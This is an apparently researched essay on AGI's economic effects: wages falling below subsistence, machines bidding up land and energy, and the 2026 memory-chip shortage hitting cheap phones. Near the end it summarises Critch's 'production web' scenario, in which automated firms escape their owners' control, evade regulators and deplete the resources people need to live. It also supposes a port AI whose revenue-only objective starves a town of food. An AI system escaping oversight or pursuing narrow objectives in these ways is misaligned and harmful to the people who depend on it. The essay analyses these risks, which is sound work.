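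| | At the start | Labour and capital up 100-fold | Technology also up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 6,310 | 63,100 |
| Wages of all people | 60 | 38 | 379 |
| Land rent | 10 | 631 | 6,310 |
| Wages and rent together | 70 | 669 | 6,690 |
| Land that a wage can rent (start = 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Restrepo's second reply holds in this example, since wages and rent together rise from 70 to 669, but landowners receive all of the gain. People who live on wages alone lose more than a third of their income and can rent only a hundredth as much land as before.

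Better technology can reverse the fall in the wage itself. Raising A by only 58 per cent would restore the wage to its old level, and a tenfold rise would lift it to 6.3 times that level. But technology raises rents by the same factor as wages, so the amount of land that a wage can rent doesn't change. In this formula, that amount depends only on the amount of land per worker, human or artificial.

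Whether wages still cover necessities depends on how much land those necessities require. Suppose a worker earns 60 and spends 30 on necessities, 6 for the use of land and 24 for other goods, so their affordability ratio is 2. After the 100-fold expansion and the tenfold improvement in technology, they earn 379. The other goods still cost 24, but the same land now costs 3,786, so the ratio falls to about 0.1. If new farming and building methods let this worker live on a tenth of the land, the ratio would recover to 0.94, still slightly too low to cover necessities.

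These results depend on the growth in labour and on the formula, which fixes land's share of income at a tenth however scarce land becomes. If the formula left out land and used exponents of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, the same expansion would leave the wage unchanged. With a land share of 1 per cent, the wage would fall by less than 5 per cent, though the amount of land a worker could rent with it would still fall 100-fold. Natural resources currently earn a small part of national income, which is a reason to expect wages measured in ordinary goods not to fall much for some time.

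Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages high for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Before then, he argues, population growth on limited land repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence, the level that just pays for a worker's necessities. He expects that pattern to return because technology cannot improve for ever. Even at 1 per cent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

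In the old pattern, wages also could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. That would no longer happen if AGI could replace the missing workers. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AGI, which might use far less energy than it takes to keep a person alive.

Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and about a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These are personal judgements, not calculated from a model, and they allow for rules that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers. The argument about the limits of technology supports the 2125 estimate much better than the 2045 one, because Barnett thinks those limits are still far away. A wage collapse within 20 years would more likely come from AGI outpacing the growth of other capital. He is still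 broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people might live on investments, public benefits or charity.

### Would customers still pay for people?

Some customers may want a person even when a machine could do the job equally well. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to watch human effort and achievement. Restrepo doubts that this preference would protect many jobs. An AI therapist might lack a human touch, he writes, but it could be available at any hour and combine the skills of the world's best therapists. He also asks whether parents who preferred a human doctor would refuse an AI that could cure their child.

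The economist Philip Trammell begins *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) with an example in which even a mild preference for human services keeps labour's share of income high. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1. As machines multiply, the person gets close to the full 10, and additional goods add almost nothing. The price of these goods then falls faster than their quantity grows, so total spending on them shrinks. Human services stay scarce because there is at most one worker per person, and eventually nearly all spending goes to them.

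Trammell thinks demand for human services probably won't keep wages high enough to cover necessities. These services take up customers' time, and machines will offer better ways to use it. Few people would go back to travelling on slow horses even if the rides were free. People might instead spend their money on other things that would stay scarce, such as natural resources and beaches.

He also expects machines to invent new goods that people want more of. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. Songs are still a tiny part of spending today because people invented cars and smartphones. Trammell finds the same pattern in soft drinks. Americans drink far more of them than they did in 1940, but the original Coca-Cola's share of sales has fallen from over 50 per cent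 to under 20 as rival drinks have appeared.

Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent. Services provided by humans would have to grow enormously to support most of the population. The income might also go to a few star performers, and then labour's share of national income would look healthy while typical workers earned very little.

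Trammell writes about labour's share of income and takes no firm position on the level of wages. He notes that in the simplest models, wages rise when machines can do everything people can, just as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero, for instance if customers came to see time spent on human services as wasted.

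### How quickly could wages fall?

Wages could fall well before machines could do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), University of Virginia economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate several ways this might happen. They break work into small tasks that differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks.

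As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula, automation raises pay by making the economy more productive and lowers it by taking over people's tasks. Investment helps workers, because more machines need more human work to go with them. The outcome is a race between automation and investment. Labour remains scarcer than capital, and better paid, only as long as

capital ÷ labour > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share only people can do

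If machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, there must be more than 4 units of capital for each unit of labour, and at 90 per cent there must be more than 9. In one illustration with 10 units of capital per unit of labour, total wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Workers' pay might therefore rise for years with little warning of a collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In two of them, machines learn every task, and the timing is based on the range of dates that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

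| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | They can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | They can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
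| Bout of automation | They learn many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh use, the wage starts at about 1.4 and falls to 0.5 in the two AGI scenarios, a drop of about 64 per cent. Someone who began with an affordability ratio of 2 would end up at about 0.7 if the cost of necessities did not change. By then, output would be growing by 18 per cent a year.

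This collapse is compatible with Restrepo's proof. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers would also earn 0.5 if machines could do nothing. They earn more at the start because capital already does much of the work and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Full automation removes this advantage and returns the wage to 0.5. Restrepo's proof rules out a wage below that level, since he compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, but it doesn't show that wages would stay at or above today's level. Thompson and colleagues make a similar criticism, that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers.

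The size of the fall depends on Korinek and Suh's assumptions. They treat a unit of capital and a unit of labour as equally productive in every task that machines can do, and in the basic model they hold the general level of technology constant. When they let AI improve technology, wages rise along with other incomes. Workers also do well in the end under the "bout of automation", but only after several years when wages might not cover necessities.

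Governments could slow the fall in wages by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh find that this could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing part of its output. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything. But if some workers are harder for machines to replace than others, a shrinking group of stars earns more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value.

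Wages do worse when the model includes an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh added one that earns 10 per cent of output to the business-as-usual scenario, in which some tasks always remain for people. Wages had risen for ever in that scenario, but with the fixed input they peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed input made further investment less profitable, so capital stopped growing fast enough to keep up with automation.

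## When would machine demand make land, energy and food dearer?

The affordability ratio depends on the cost of necessities as well as on income, and AI could raise that cost in two ways. Machines need land, energy and materials, so their owners would compete with people for them. Automation could also make many goods so cheap that people have more money to bid against each other for things machines can't multiply, such as homes in popular cities. If machine owners take more land, less remains for people as a whole. Bidding among people doesn't reduce that total, but poorer people may lose out.

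### How far would prices rise?

Suppose AI doubles the amount of electricity that buyers want at today's price. The price then rises until suppliers produce as much as buyers still want. It rises less if suppliers can easily produce more, and if buyers can easily use less or switch to something else. Economists measure each of these responses as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. If both elasticities stay constant,

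new price ÷ old price = (growth in demand)^(1 ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity))

"Growth in demand" here means the factor by which demand at the old price has grown, which is 2 in this example. The table is based on a demand elasticity of 0.5 and on people and machines cutting back equally as the price rises.

| Supply elasticity | Price compared with before | Amount people buy compared with before |
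|---|---|---|
| 0 (supply cannot grow) | 4 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 71% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 84% |
| 3.5 | 1.2 times | 92% |

The supply elasticity of most resources depends on how long suppliers have to respond. Few suppliers can open a mine or finish a power station within a year, but an industry can build many in twenty years. The supply of land in the middle of a city stays nearly fixed however long people wait. If the rent on a plot there rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the owner earns 3,000 more without providing anything extra. Economists call this kind of income a scarcity rent.

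Producers can also replace a scarce input with others, as when a developer builds upwards to save land. If this is difficult, land's share of income keeps rising as machines multiply, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017). This happens when the elasticity of substitution is below 1, which means that producers reduce their use of land relative to other inputs by less than 1 per cent when its relative price rises by 1 per cent.

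Suppose land earns 10 per cent of income and all other inputs grow tenfold. Land's share rises to 53 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and falls to about 3 per cent if it is 2. If the elasticity is 1, the share stays at 10 per cent, as in the textbook formula used earlier for wages.

### What if machines compete with people for land?

Korinek and Stiglitz, like Barnett, conclude that real wages would eventually fall if machines could replace workers but nobody could make more land. Workers can lose even if their wages still buy as many manufactured goods as before, because they also have to pay for housing. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a city in which rich property owners take the homes near the centre. Workers move to the edge, where housing is cheaper, and spend more time commuting.

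The end of the paper is more speculative. It revisits a pattern Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which population growth pushes wages down to subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz suppose that AI systems act for themselves and spend their earnings on making more AI systems. AI systems quickly become cheaper to make, since the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, while the food and housing a person needs change little.

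People gain at first in the economy that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. AI systems produce a great deal, and most of the scarce materials they use, such as silicon, matter little to people. As the systems multiply, they also compete for land and energy, which become too expensive for people. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if enough couples decide they cannot afford children. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that following this argument takes "a certain suspension of disbelief".

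Korinek set out the mechanism in a conference presentation, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018). In his simplest example, output depends on land and on the combined work of people and machines. A person needs food and shelter, and a machine needs energy and parts, which can be called its upkeep. Adding machines pays as long as each one produces more than its upkeep. As they multiply on the same land, each additional machine adds less, until it only just covers its upkeep. At that point,

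share of a person's needs that the wage covers = person's output per unit of upkeep ÷ machine's output per unit of upkeep

Suppose land earns 20 per cent of output, and people without machines can just cover their needs, with 80 per cent of their income coming from work and 20 per cent from land. Machines then arrive that produce twice as much per unit of upkeep as a person. If the number of people stays the same, the model gives these results:

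| | Without machines | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of needs covered by wages | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of needs that land rent could cover | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Affordability ratio if people own all the land | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Affordability ratio of someone who owns no land | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The same machines therefore make landowners much richer and everyone else much poorer. This can happen even if machines own no property, because a tenant is in the same position if the land belongs to a few rich people or to a company that keeps reinvesting its profits in machines. Korinek suggests that high-tech corporations may be an early version of property-owning machines, because they absorb large amounts of resources while their shareholders have little control.

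Korinek finds that as machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall towards zero, with three exceptions. The first is if people keep the income from scarce resources because AI systems have no property rights. The second is if AI systems have no use for any of the scarce resources needed to produce people's necessities. The third is if human labour remains essential for something AI systems need. Full automation rules out the third, and machines' use of land and energy rules out the second, so in this model people's survival depends on what they own.

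Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest restricting sales of land to AI systems and giving people permanent rights to some energy. Neither source estimates when the competition would begin or how severe it would be. That depends on how much land and energy the machines use, which these models do not measure.

### What if people spend their savings on scarce things?

Cheap automated goods could push up rents even if machines used no land. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) works out when this would happen. The paper is a September preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations, simulations and drafting, and says a final human check of the proofs is still to come. But the central result takes only a few lines of algebra, so readers can check it themselves.

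People in Song's model buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general good that stands for everything else. Producers make the automated good out of the general good. Let M be the total amount of the general good, q the price of the automated good and X its quantity. Total spending on the automated good is then qX, and people consume the remaining M − qX of the general good. Tenants' rent is landlords' income, so it doesn't change the total that people can spend on other things.

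Song assumes preferences under which each person spends a constant multiple, k, of what they spend on the general good on land. Adding everyone together gives

total rent = k × (M − qX)

Rent therefore rises only if spending on automated goods falls, and a lower price doesn't guarantee that. Suppose M is 100, k is 1 and automation cuts the price of the automated good from 10 to 1:

| | Price | Quantity bought | Spending on automated goods | Total rent |
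|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 4 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy twice as much | 1 | 8 | 8 | 92 |
| People buy ten times as much | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy fifteen times as much | 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Rents rise if people soon have enough of what machines make. Philip Trammell argues that machines will keep inventing new goods that people want. If so, spending on those goods would hold rents down.

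In this model, people as a group have the same amount of land even when rent rises, because only people buy it and the amount never changes. The share each person gets is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. When k is 1, the two count equally, so someone who has 1 per cent of the other purchasing power and owns no land gets half a per cent of the land. Automation can still hurt this person by moving purchasing power to others.

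The model leaves out machines that bid for land, so it can't predict what a boom in data centres or solar farms would do to rents. Its exact result also depends on the preferences it assumes. Higher rents might lead people to build more homes, which would change the price.

Song adds that a resource in fixed supply doesn't always earn a large rent. In one simulation, better technology lets a fixed stock of compute do more work while demand for output stays fixed, and the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, compute strictly limits output to less than people want, and the rent rises from about 446 to 607. The rent on farmland could also fall or rise, depending on whether yields grow faster than demand for its crops.

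### What have prices done so far?

The world economy has grown enormously since 1900, which partly tests whether growth makes natural resources dearer. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2017) examined the prices of 40 commodities since 1850, including grains, metals and oil. It found that goods farmers grow have mostly become cheaper after inflation, while many goods extracted from the ground, especially energy, have become dearer. An update covering 42 commodities, *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024), puts the overall price rise at 41 per cent between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28 per cent a year.

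Even that small rise depends on the years chosen. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in real terms ten years later, but all five became cheaper. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reports that Jacks's full index was still below its 1980 level in 2024. He regards the evidence on the long-run trend as mixed and any increase as very modest.

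House prices have risen much faster. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger assembled house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. They estimated land prices by removing construction costs from house prices, assuming that land makes up half of a house's value. The table compares their results with Jacks's index, all adjusted for inflation.

| | Period | Total increase | Average a year |
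|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities | 1950–2023 | 1.5 times | 0.5% |
| Construction costs | 1950–2012 | 1.5 times | 0.7% |
| Houses | 1950–2012 | 3.3 times | 1.9% |
| Residential land | 1950–2012 | 7.5 times | 3.3% |

Land accounts for 84 per cent of the increase in house prices. The figure stays between 76 and 92 per cent if land's share of a house's value is anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. This is consistent with the supply elasticities, since companies can open new mines but cannot add land to a city centre.

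Growth doesn't always raise the price of land. Knoll and colleagues found that residential land was no more expensive in the middle of the twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, although incomes and populations had grown substantially. Laws also create some of the scarcity. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman says that housing in New York and San Francisco is priced at several times its construction cost because the law effectively bans much local construction. Legal scarcity raises rents just as physical scarcity does, but governments can reduce it by changing building rules.

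Real farmland prices more than doubled between 1900 and 2012 in the 11 countries that Knoll and colleagues could compare, while the real price of grain fell. Farmers could pay more for a field and still sell cheaper grain because each hectare produced more.

This record may be a poor guide to an economy in which machines multiply quickly. Jacks found that when large countries industrialised and built cities, demand for energy, metals and minerals outgrew production capacity, and prices stayed above trend for years, sometimes decades. High prices eventually encouraged exploration and new technology, but that would come too late for a household that could not pay for heating in the meantime.

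### Why farmland would run short before energy

A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy (a terawatt is a trillion watts). People use about 20 terawatts of energy in total, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth (Shulman gives rougher figures of 10 and 200,000). Human energy use is therefore about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth, and the energy people need from food equals about 4 per cent of that use.

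Collecting sunlight takes space, so energy is more limited than these totals suggest. People farm roughly 48 million square kilometres, about a third of it for crops and the rest as pasture. That land yields 0.8 terawatts of food, or only 0.017 watts per square metre. Average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere is about 340 watts per square metre. A solar farm that turned 6 per cent of this into electricity would produce about 20 watts per square metre, roughly 1,200 times as much energy as the same area of farmland yields in food.

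At that rate, solar farms could supply all the energy people use today from 1 million square kilometres, an area equal to about 2 per cent of the world's farmland. If energy use grew 50-fold, they would need 50 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the farmland in the world. Land would become scarce long before sunlight did, because even then the solar farms would produce only about 0.6 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth.

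Solar farm owners may prefer flat, accessible land that also suits farmers, even though they could build in deserts or at sea. If electricity sold for 2 cents a kilowatt-hour and wheat for $250 a tonne, a hectare of the solar farm described above would earn about $35,000 a year, compared with $2,000 for a hectare producing 8 tonnes of wheat. Even after paying for panels, the solar farm's owner might be able to outbid a farmer for the land.

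Farmers keep most of their land today partly because demand for electricity is limited. Once solar farms meet that demand, extra power sells for very little, so there is no reason to cover another field with panels. Farmers would lose this protection if machines could always use more power profitably.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that a tiny share of the income in a vast economy would buy only a tiny amount of food if most of the growth were in virtual goods while food stayed scarce and other users competed for the means to produce it. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo cites biofuel as a precedent, which uses crops that people could eat and which he links to recent famines.

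Shulman calculates that collecting 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 AI systems as energy-efficient as a human brain. But even if solar panels turned a fifth of the sunlight that hit them into electricity, converting 5 per cent of the total would mean covering a quarter of the planet. That is nearly the area of all its land, so people could keep their farms only if most of the panels went over the oceans or into space.

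### Could people grow food on less land?

Cheap energy could also reduce the need for farmland. Pueyo argues that if technology were advanced enough, most shortages of materials would become shortages of energy. For instance, people could recover minerals scattered through the environment if they had enough energy.

Food could work the same way if people grew it indoors under electric light or used electricity to feed edible microbes. Suppose 1 per cent of the electricity ended up as energy in food. Feeding one person would take 10,000 watts, and feeding 8 billion would take 80 terawatts, four times the world's present energy use. Solar farms supplying that much power would cover 4 million square kilometres, about a twelfth of today's farmland.

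Producing food indoors would put an upper limit on food prices, because farmers could not charge much more for a crop than it cost to produce the same food indoors. At an assumed efficiency of 1 per cent, the electricity to feed one person would cost about $1,750 a year at 2 cents a kilowatt-hour and about $8,800 at 10 cents. Buildings and equipment would add to both figures. If machines bid up the price of electricity, indoor food would become more expensive too, so indoor production would protect people from scarce land only while energy stayed cheap.

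People could also save land without new technology by eating less meat, since about two thirds of farmland is pasture. Housing needs land too, but a tall building can hold many homes on one plot.

### Waste heat and industry in space

Nearly all the energy people and machines use ends up as heat. Present energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface of about 510 million square kilometres. Adding another 1 watt per square metre would take 510 terawatts, about 25 times present use. On standard estimates of climate response, that would eventually warm the planet by roughly three quarters of a degree Celsius, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

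Some energy sources add more heat than others. Sunlight that falls on the ground mostly turns into heat anyway, so a solar farm adds heat only to the extent that its panels are darker than the surface they cover. Nuclear power adds new heat, and Pueyo points out that solar power beamed down from satellites does too. An economy that used fusion or power from space to spare farmland would therefore reach the heat limit sooner.

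In the interview, Shulman describes waste heat as the hardest physical limit to growth on Earth, and one that would push industry into space. Computer chips could run on solar power in orbit and send back only their results, such as the design of a new drug, so the heat would stay in space. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to release heat.

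Moving computers into space might not keep prices on Earth low. Unless a government forced it to, a company would have little reason to move until land and power on Earth cost more than launching the computers and running them in space. By then, people would be paying those higher prices too. Cheaper launches would lower the price at which companies began to leave.

How soon any of this matters depends on how fast energy use grows:

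| Growth in energy use each year | Years to reach 25 times present use (1 watt of heat per square metre) | Years to reach 50 times present use (solar farms as large as all farmland) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 163 | 198 |
| 18% | 19 | 24 |
| 100% | 5 | 6 |

The middle row uses the output growth from Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, though energy use might grow more slowly than output. Physical limits on energy and farmland are a problem for later centuries if growth stays near 2 per cent, but the economy could reach them within a few decades or sooner if machines build more machines as fast as Shulman expects.

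Energy use cannot grow that fast unless supply grows with it. Until growth reaches the physical limits, prices would depend more on how quickly companies can build power stations, grids and mines. Shulman acknowledges that rich countries often restrict this kind of construction, but he expects some governments to allow it because the profits would be so large. He cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that has attracted development this way. Electricity is expensive to move over long distances, so new power stations there would do little to lower electricity prices for households in a country that restricted building while its own data centres kept growing.

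## How could infrastructure stop serving people without anyone intending it?

Ordinary business decisions can take a service away from people even if nobody wants to harm them. A factory may sell to whoever pays most, or a network operator may close a line that has too few customers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an economy built around AI could neglect the supply chains people depend on. Something similar has already happened to buyers of cheap phones.

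### Selling to the higher bidder

Phones, laptops and AI systems all need memory chips. AI data centres buy a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, which factories make from the same silicon wafers as ordinary working memory, or DRAM. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, high-bandwidth memory sells for about 30 per cent more, so manufacturers have moved production towards it. A Samsung executive said high-bandwidth memory could make up nearly 30 per cent of DRAM output in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2026. Data centres also buy ordinary DRAM, and one projection puts their share of the world's 2026 supply at roughly 70 per cent.

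Three companies make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. One of them, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop shipping products under Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand, by the end of February 2026. It wanted to improve supply to its "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments" (Micron, 2025). Micron still sells memory to businesses, but CRN Asia's *Crucial's 29-year run ends as Micron pivots entirely to enterprise memory* reported that consumer supply now depended on only two manufacturers, Samsung and SK Hynix.

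Shoppers soon noticed the shortage of memory chips. A shop manager in Hong Kong told the news agency AFP that 16 gigabytes of memory now cost HK$1,500, up from HK$300 to HK$400 (*AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the prices of some chips rose tenfold in a year. Motorola halved the storage in its newest Edge phone and raised its price by $50.

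The market research firm IDC expects the cheapest phones to be worst affected. The table compares 2025 with IDC's forecast for 2027, as reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The 2025 figures for average price and for computers are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2027 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phones shipped | 1,270 million | 953 million | −25% |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
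| Phones at $200 or more | 737 million | 773 million | +5% |
| Average phone price | $455 | $682 | +50% |
| Personal computers shipped | 296 million | 227 million | −23% |

Phones under $200 account for the entire fall. Shipments of more expensive phones rise slightly, partly because higher prices push some cheap models above $200. IDC also expects the industry's revenue to grow by 1.9 per cent in 2027, so phone makers can lose hundreds of millions of low-priced sales without losing revenue. Shipments fall more steeply in poorer regions. According to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026), IDC expects 2027 shipments to fall by 20.1 per cent in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3 per cent in the United States.

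These forecasts change quickly. In August, IDC's analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) forecast in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that shipments would fall by 16.7 per cent that year. IDC now estimates a fall of 14 per cent for 2026, but has since become much more pessimistic about 2027. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects phone shipments to fall by only 6 per cent in 2027.

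Manufacturers are building new factories, and Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. IDC still doesn't expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, because it thinks manufacturers will offer the new capacity to AI and server companies first. Samsung's chief financial officer expects supply to stay tight through 2028, and SK Hynix's expects the same through 2030. Both companies gain if buyers believe these forecasts, since worried buyers sign long contracts at high prices. Earlier memory shortages ended in gluts, and this one could too.

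People need phones less than they need food, and many can keep an old phone for longer. But manufacturers took only about two years to move much of a basic input to richer buyers, without planning to deprive poorer ones. If people needed that input to stay alive, they could not wait until 2028 for the shortage to end.

### Sharing fixed costs among fewer customers

People can also lose a service when other customers leave it. Railways, water systems and phone networks cost a great deal to maintain however many people use them. To break even, the operator has to charge

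price = fixed cost ÷ number of customers + cost of serving each customer

Suppose a network costs 1,000,000 a year to run, however many people use it, plus 20 for each customer. With 10,000 customers, the price that covers its costs is 120 a year. With 2,000, it is 520, even though the network is no worse and the remaining customers have done nothing differently. If half of them can't afford 520 and leave, the price for the other 1,000 rises to 1,020, and more of them leave.

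An operator could keep a network running for years after it had stopped being worth replacing. Much of the fixed cost may be money the operator spent long ago on construction, so it can continue the service as long as customers cover the running costs. It may then close the network when an expensive repair is due.

Many people in Britain without cars lost their local railway lines largely because other people had bought cars. In 1963 the British Railways Board, under Richard Beeching, reported that a third of the network's route mileage carried only 1 per cent of its passenger traffic. Travellers had been switching to cars and buses, but the lines still needed track, signals and staff. The board proposed closing more than 2,000 stations and about 5,000 miles of line to passengers, and the government approved most of the closures. Buses replaced some of the trains, but many of those bus routes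 later closed too.

The passengers who left had found something they preferred. In an economy run by AI, customers might instead leave because their wages had fallen, and they would then have no alternative. But machines could also make a network cheaper for people. In the example, if only 2,000 people remained but machines used as much of the service as 8,000 customers, the price would stay at 120. People would gain from this only if a network suited to machines also met their own needs.

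### Designing for the main user

A service can keep running and still become useless to some of its customers. In 2022 the largest US mobile companies shut down their 3G networks and reused the radio frequencies for 4G and 5G. Most customers already had newer phones and benefited from faster connections. But older phones stopped working, as did some medical alarms and emergency-call systems in cars. Paying the phone company more would not have helped their owners, who needed a new device.

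AI memory has a similar limitation. Manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory chips and mount them beside a processor, so they don't fit a home computer's memory slot. If demand from AI companies collapsed, factories could use their wafers for ordinary memory again, but the finished AI chips would be little use to people who wanted laptops.

More of the economy could change in this way if most customers were machines. A food wholesaler might take orders only from other companies' software, sell only by the lorryload, and change its prices every second. A person with enough money for a week's groceries could not buy them there. A household could easily get around some of these barriers by having its own AI system place orders or pool them with its neighbours' orders. But software could not help a household whose town no longer had a warehouse or a road suitable for deliveries.

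### Rules that leave out need

Companies often allocate scarce capacity by a rule, such as earning the most revenue or handling the most goods. Neither rule depends on how badly a customer needs something.

Suppose a port has 100 unloading slots a day. A robot manufacturer will pay 500 per container to bring in machine parts, and each container takes one slot. A nearby town needs ten containers of food. Each takes two slots because it needs refrigeration and inspection, and the town can pay only 600 per container.

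| Use of the 100 slots | Containers handled | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 containers of machine parts | 100 | 50,000 |
| 80 of machine parts and 10 of food | 90 | 46,000 |

The port leaves the food out whether it maximises revenue or the number of containers. If the town could pay 1,200 a container, revenue with the food would be 52,000, and a port that maximised revenue would bring it in. A port that maximised the number of containers would still leave it out, because food takes up more slots. Neither calculation depends on whether the town has a month of food in store or none.

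A human manager might hear that the town was running out of food and break the rule. If the port's owners gave the job to an AI system and told it only to maximise revenue, people could no longer count on such exceptions. The owners could prevent this by telling the system to unload the food first, but they would have to think of it or be required to.

The memory shortage has produced a mild case of this. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes defence communications equipment, had ordered servers months ahead to meet a deadline. According to Hindustan Times, the supplier told W5 that the servers were on their way, then days later sent them to a "more important order". A W5 vice president said the manufacturer had told the company it was not important enough because it was neither a major corporation nor a large data centre operator. W5 met its deadline by buying from three smaller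 manufacturers, which cost an extra $2,000 and required some additional testing. The town in the example would need another port to get around the problem as W5 did.

### The production web

Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote about autonomous corporations in *ARCHES*. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) later described how a whole imaginary economy, the "production web", might drift away from human needs.

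The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it soon replaces most managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities can make deals with one another faster than with firms run by people. Together with robotic factories, they can eventually supply all their own needs without buying from outside the group. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

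People live well at this stage because the firms sell them a wide variety of goods at very low prices. Those low prices also make the firms hard to control, because courts judge monopolies by their effect on consumers and see only cheap goods. Regulators have little to inspect because the firms trade in digital currencies. Each firm's aim is roughly to maximise production, but nobody can say exactly what its software is optimising for. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

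By the time people agree that the firms are a danger, they depend on the firms' well-defended facilities for their basic needs. The firms no longer need to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can't survive.

Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. Critch argues that competition to produce more would drive the process no matter who took each step, so fixing or shutting down one company would not stop it. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and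 that person catches up.

Competition might be weaker than Critch's story requires. Suppose one firm reinvests all its income and grows by 20 per cent a year, while another spends 1 per cent of its income on people's needs and grows by 19.8 per cent. After 50 years, the second firm is only 8 per cent smaller than it would have been without this spending. So a firm could look after people for a long time without being driven out of business, if its owners could still make it do so. The story depends much more on firms escaping their owners' control, which happens while everyone is prosperous, than on the cost of keeping people alive.

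### Would new suppliers step in?

Many economists would expect markets to prevent most of this. If people want food and can pay for it, then when one company stops selling it, another can profit by doing so. People could make up a tiny part of a huge economy and still be worth serving, as the earlier arithmetic on shrinking shares showed. Cheap AI might also make it easier to start a business.

A new supplier will enter if customers can pay enough to cover its costs, including the cost of inputs at the price other users would pay for them. Suppose the network has only 2,000 customers left, and each can pay at most 300 a year. The old network has to charge 520, but an entrant might build a simpler one with a fixed cost of 400,000 and a cost of 40 per customer.

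| | Most that each customer can pay | Price that covers costs | Does a supplier enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 300 | 520 | No |
| Simpler network | 300 | 240 | Yes |
| Simpler network after machines bid up inputs to 150 per customer | 300 | 350 | No |
| Simpler network after customers' incomes fall | 200 | 240 | No |

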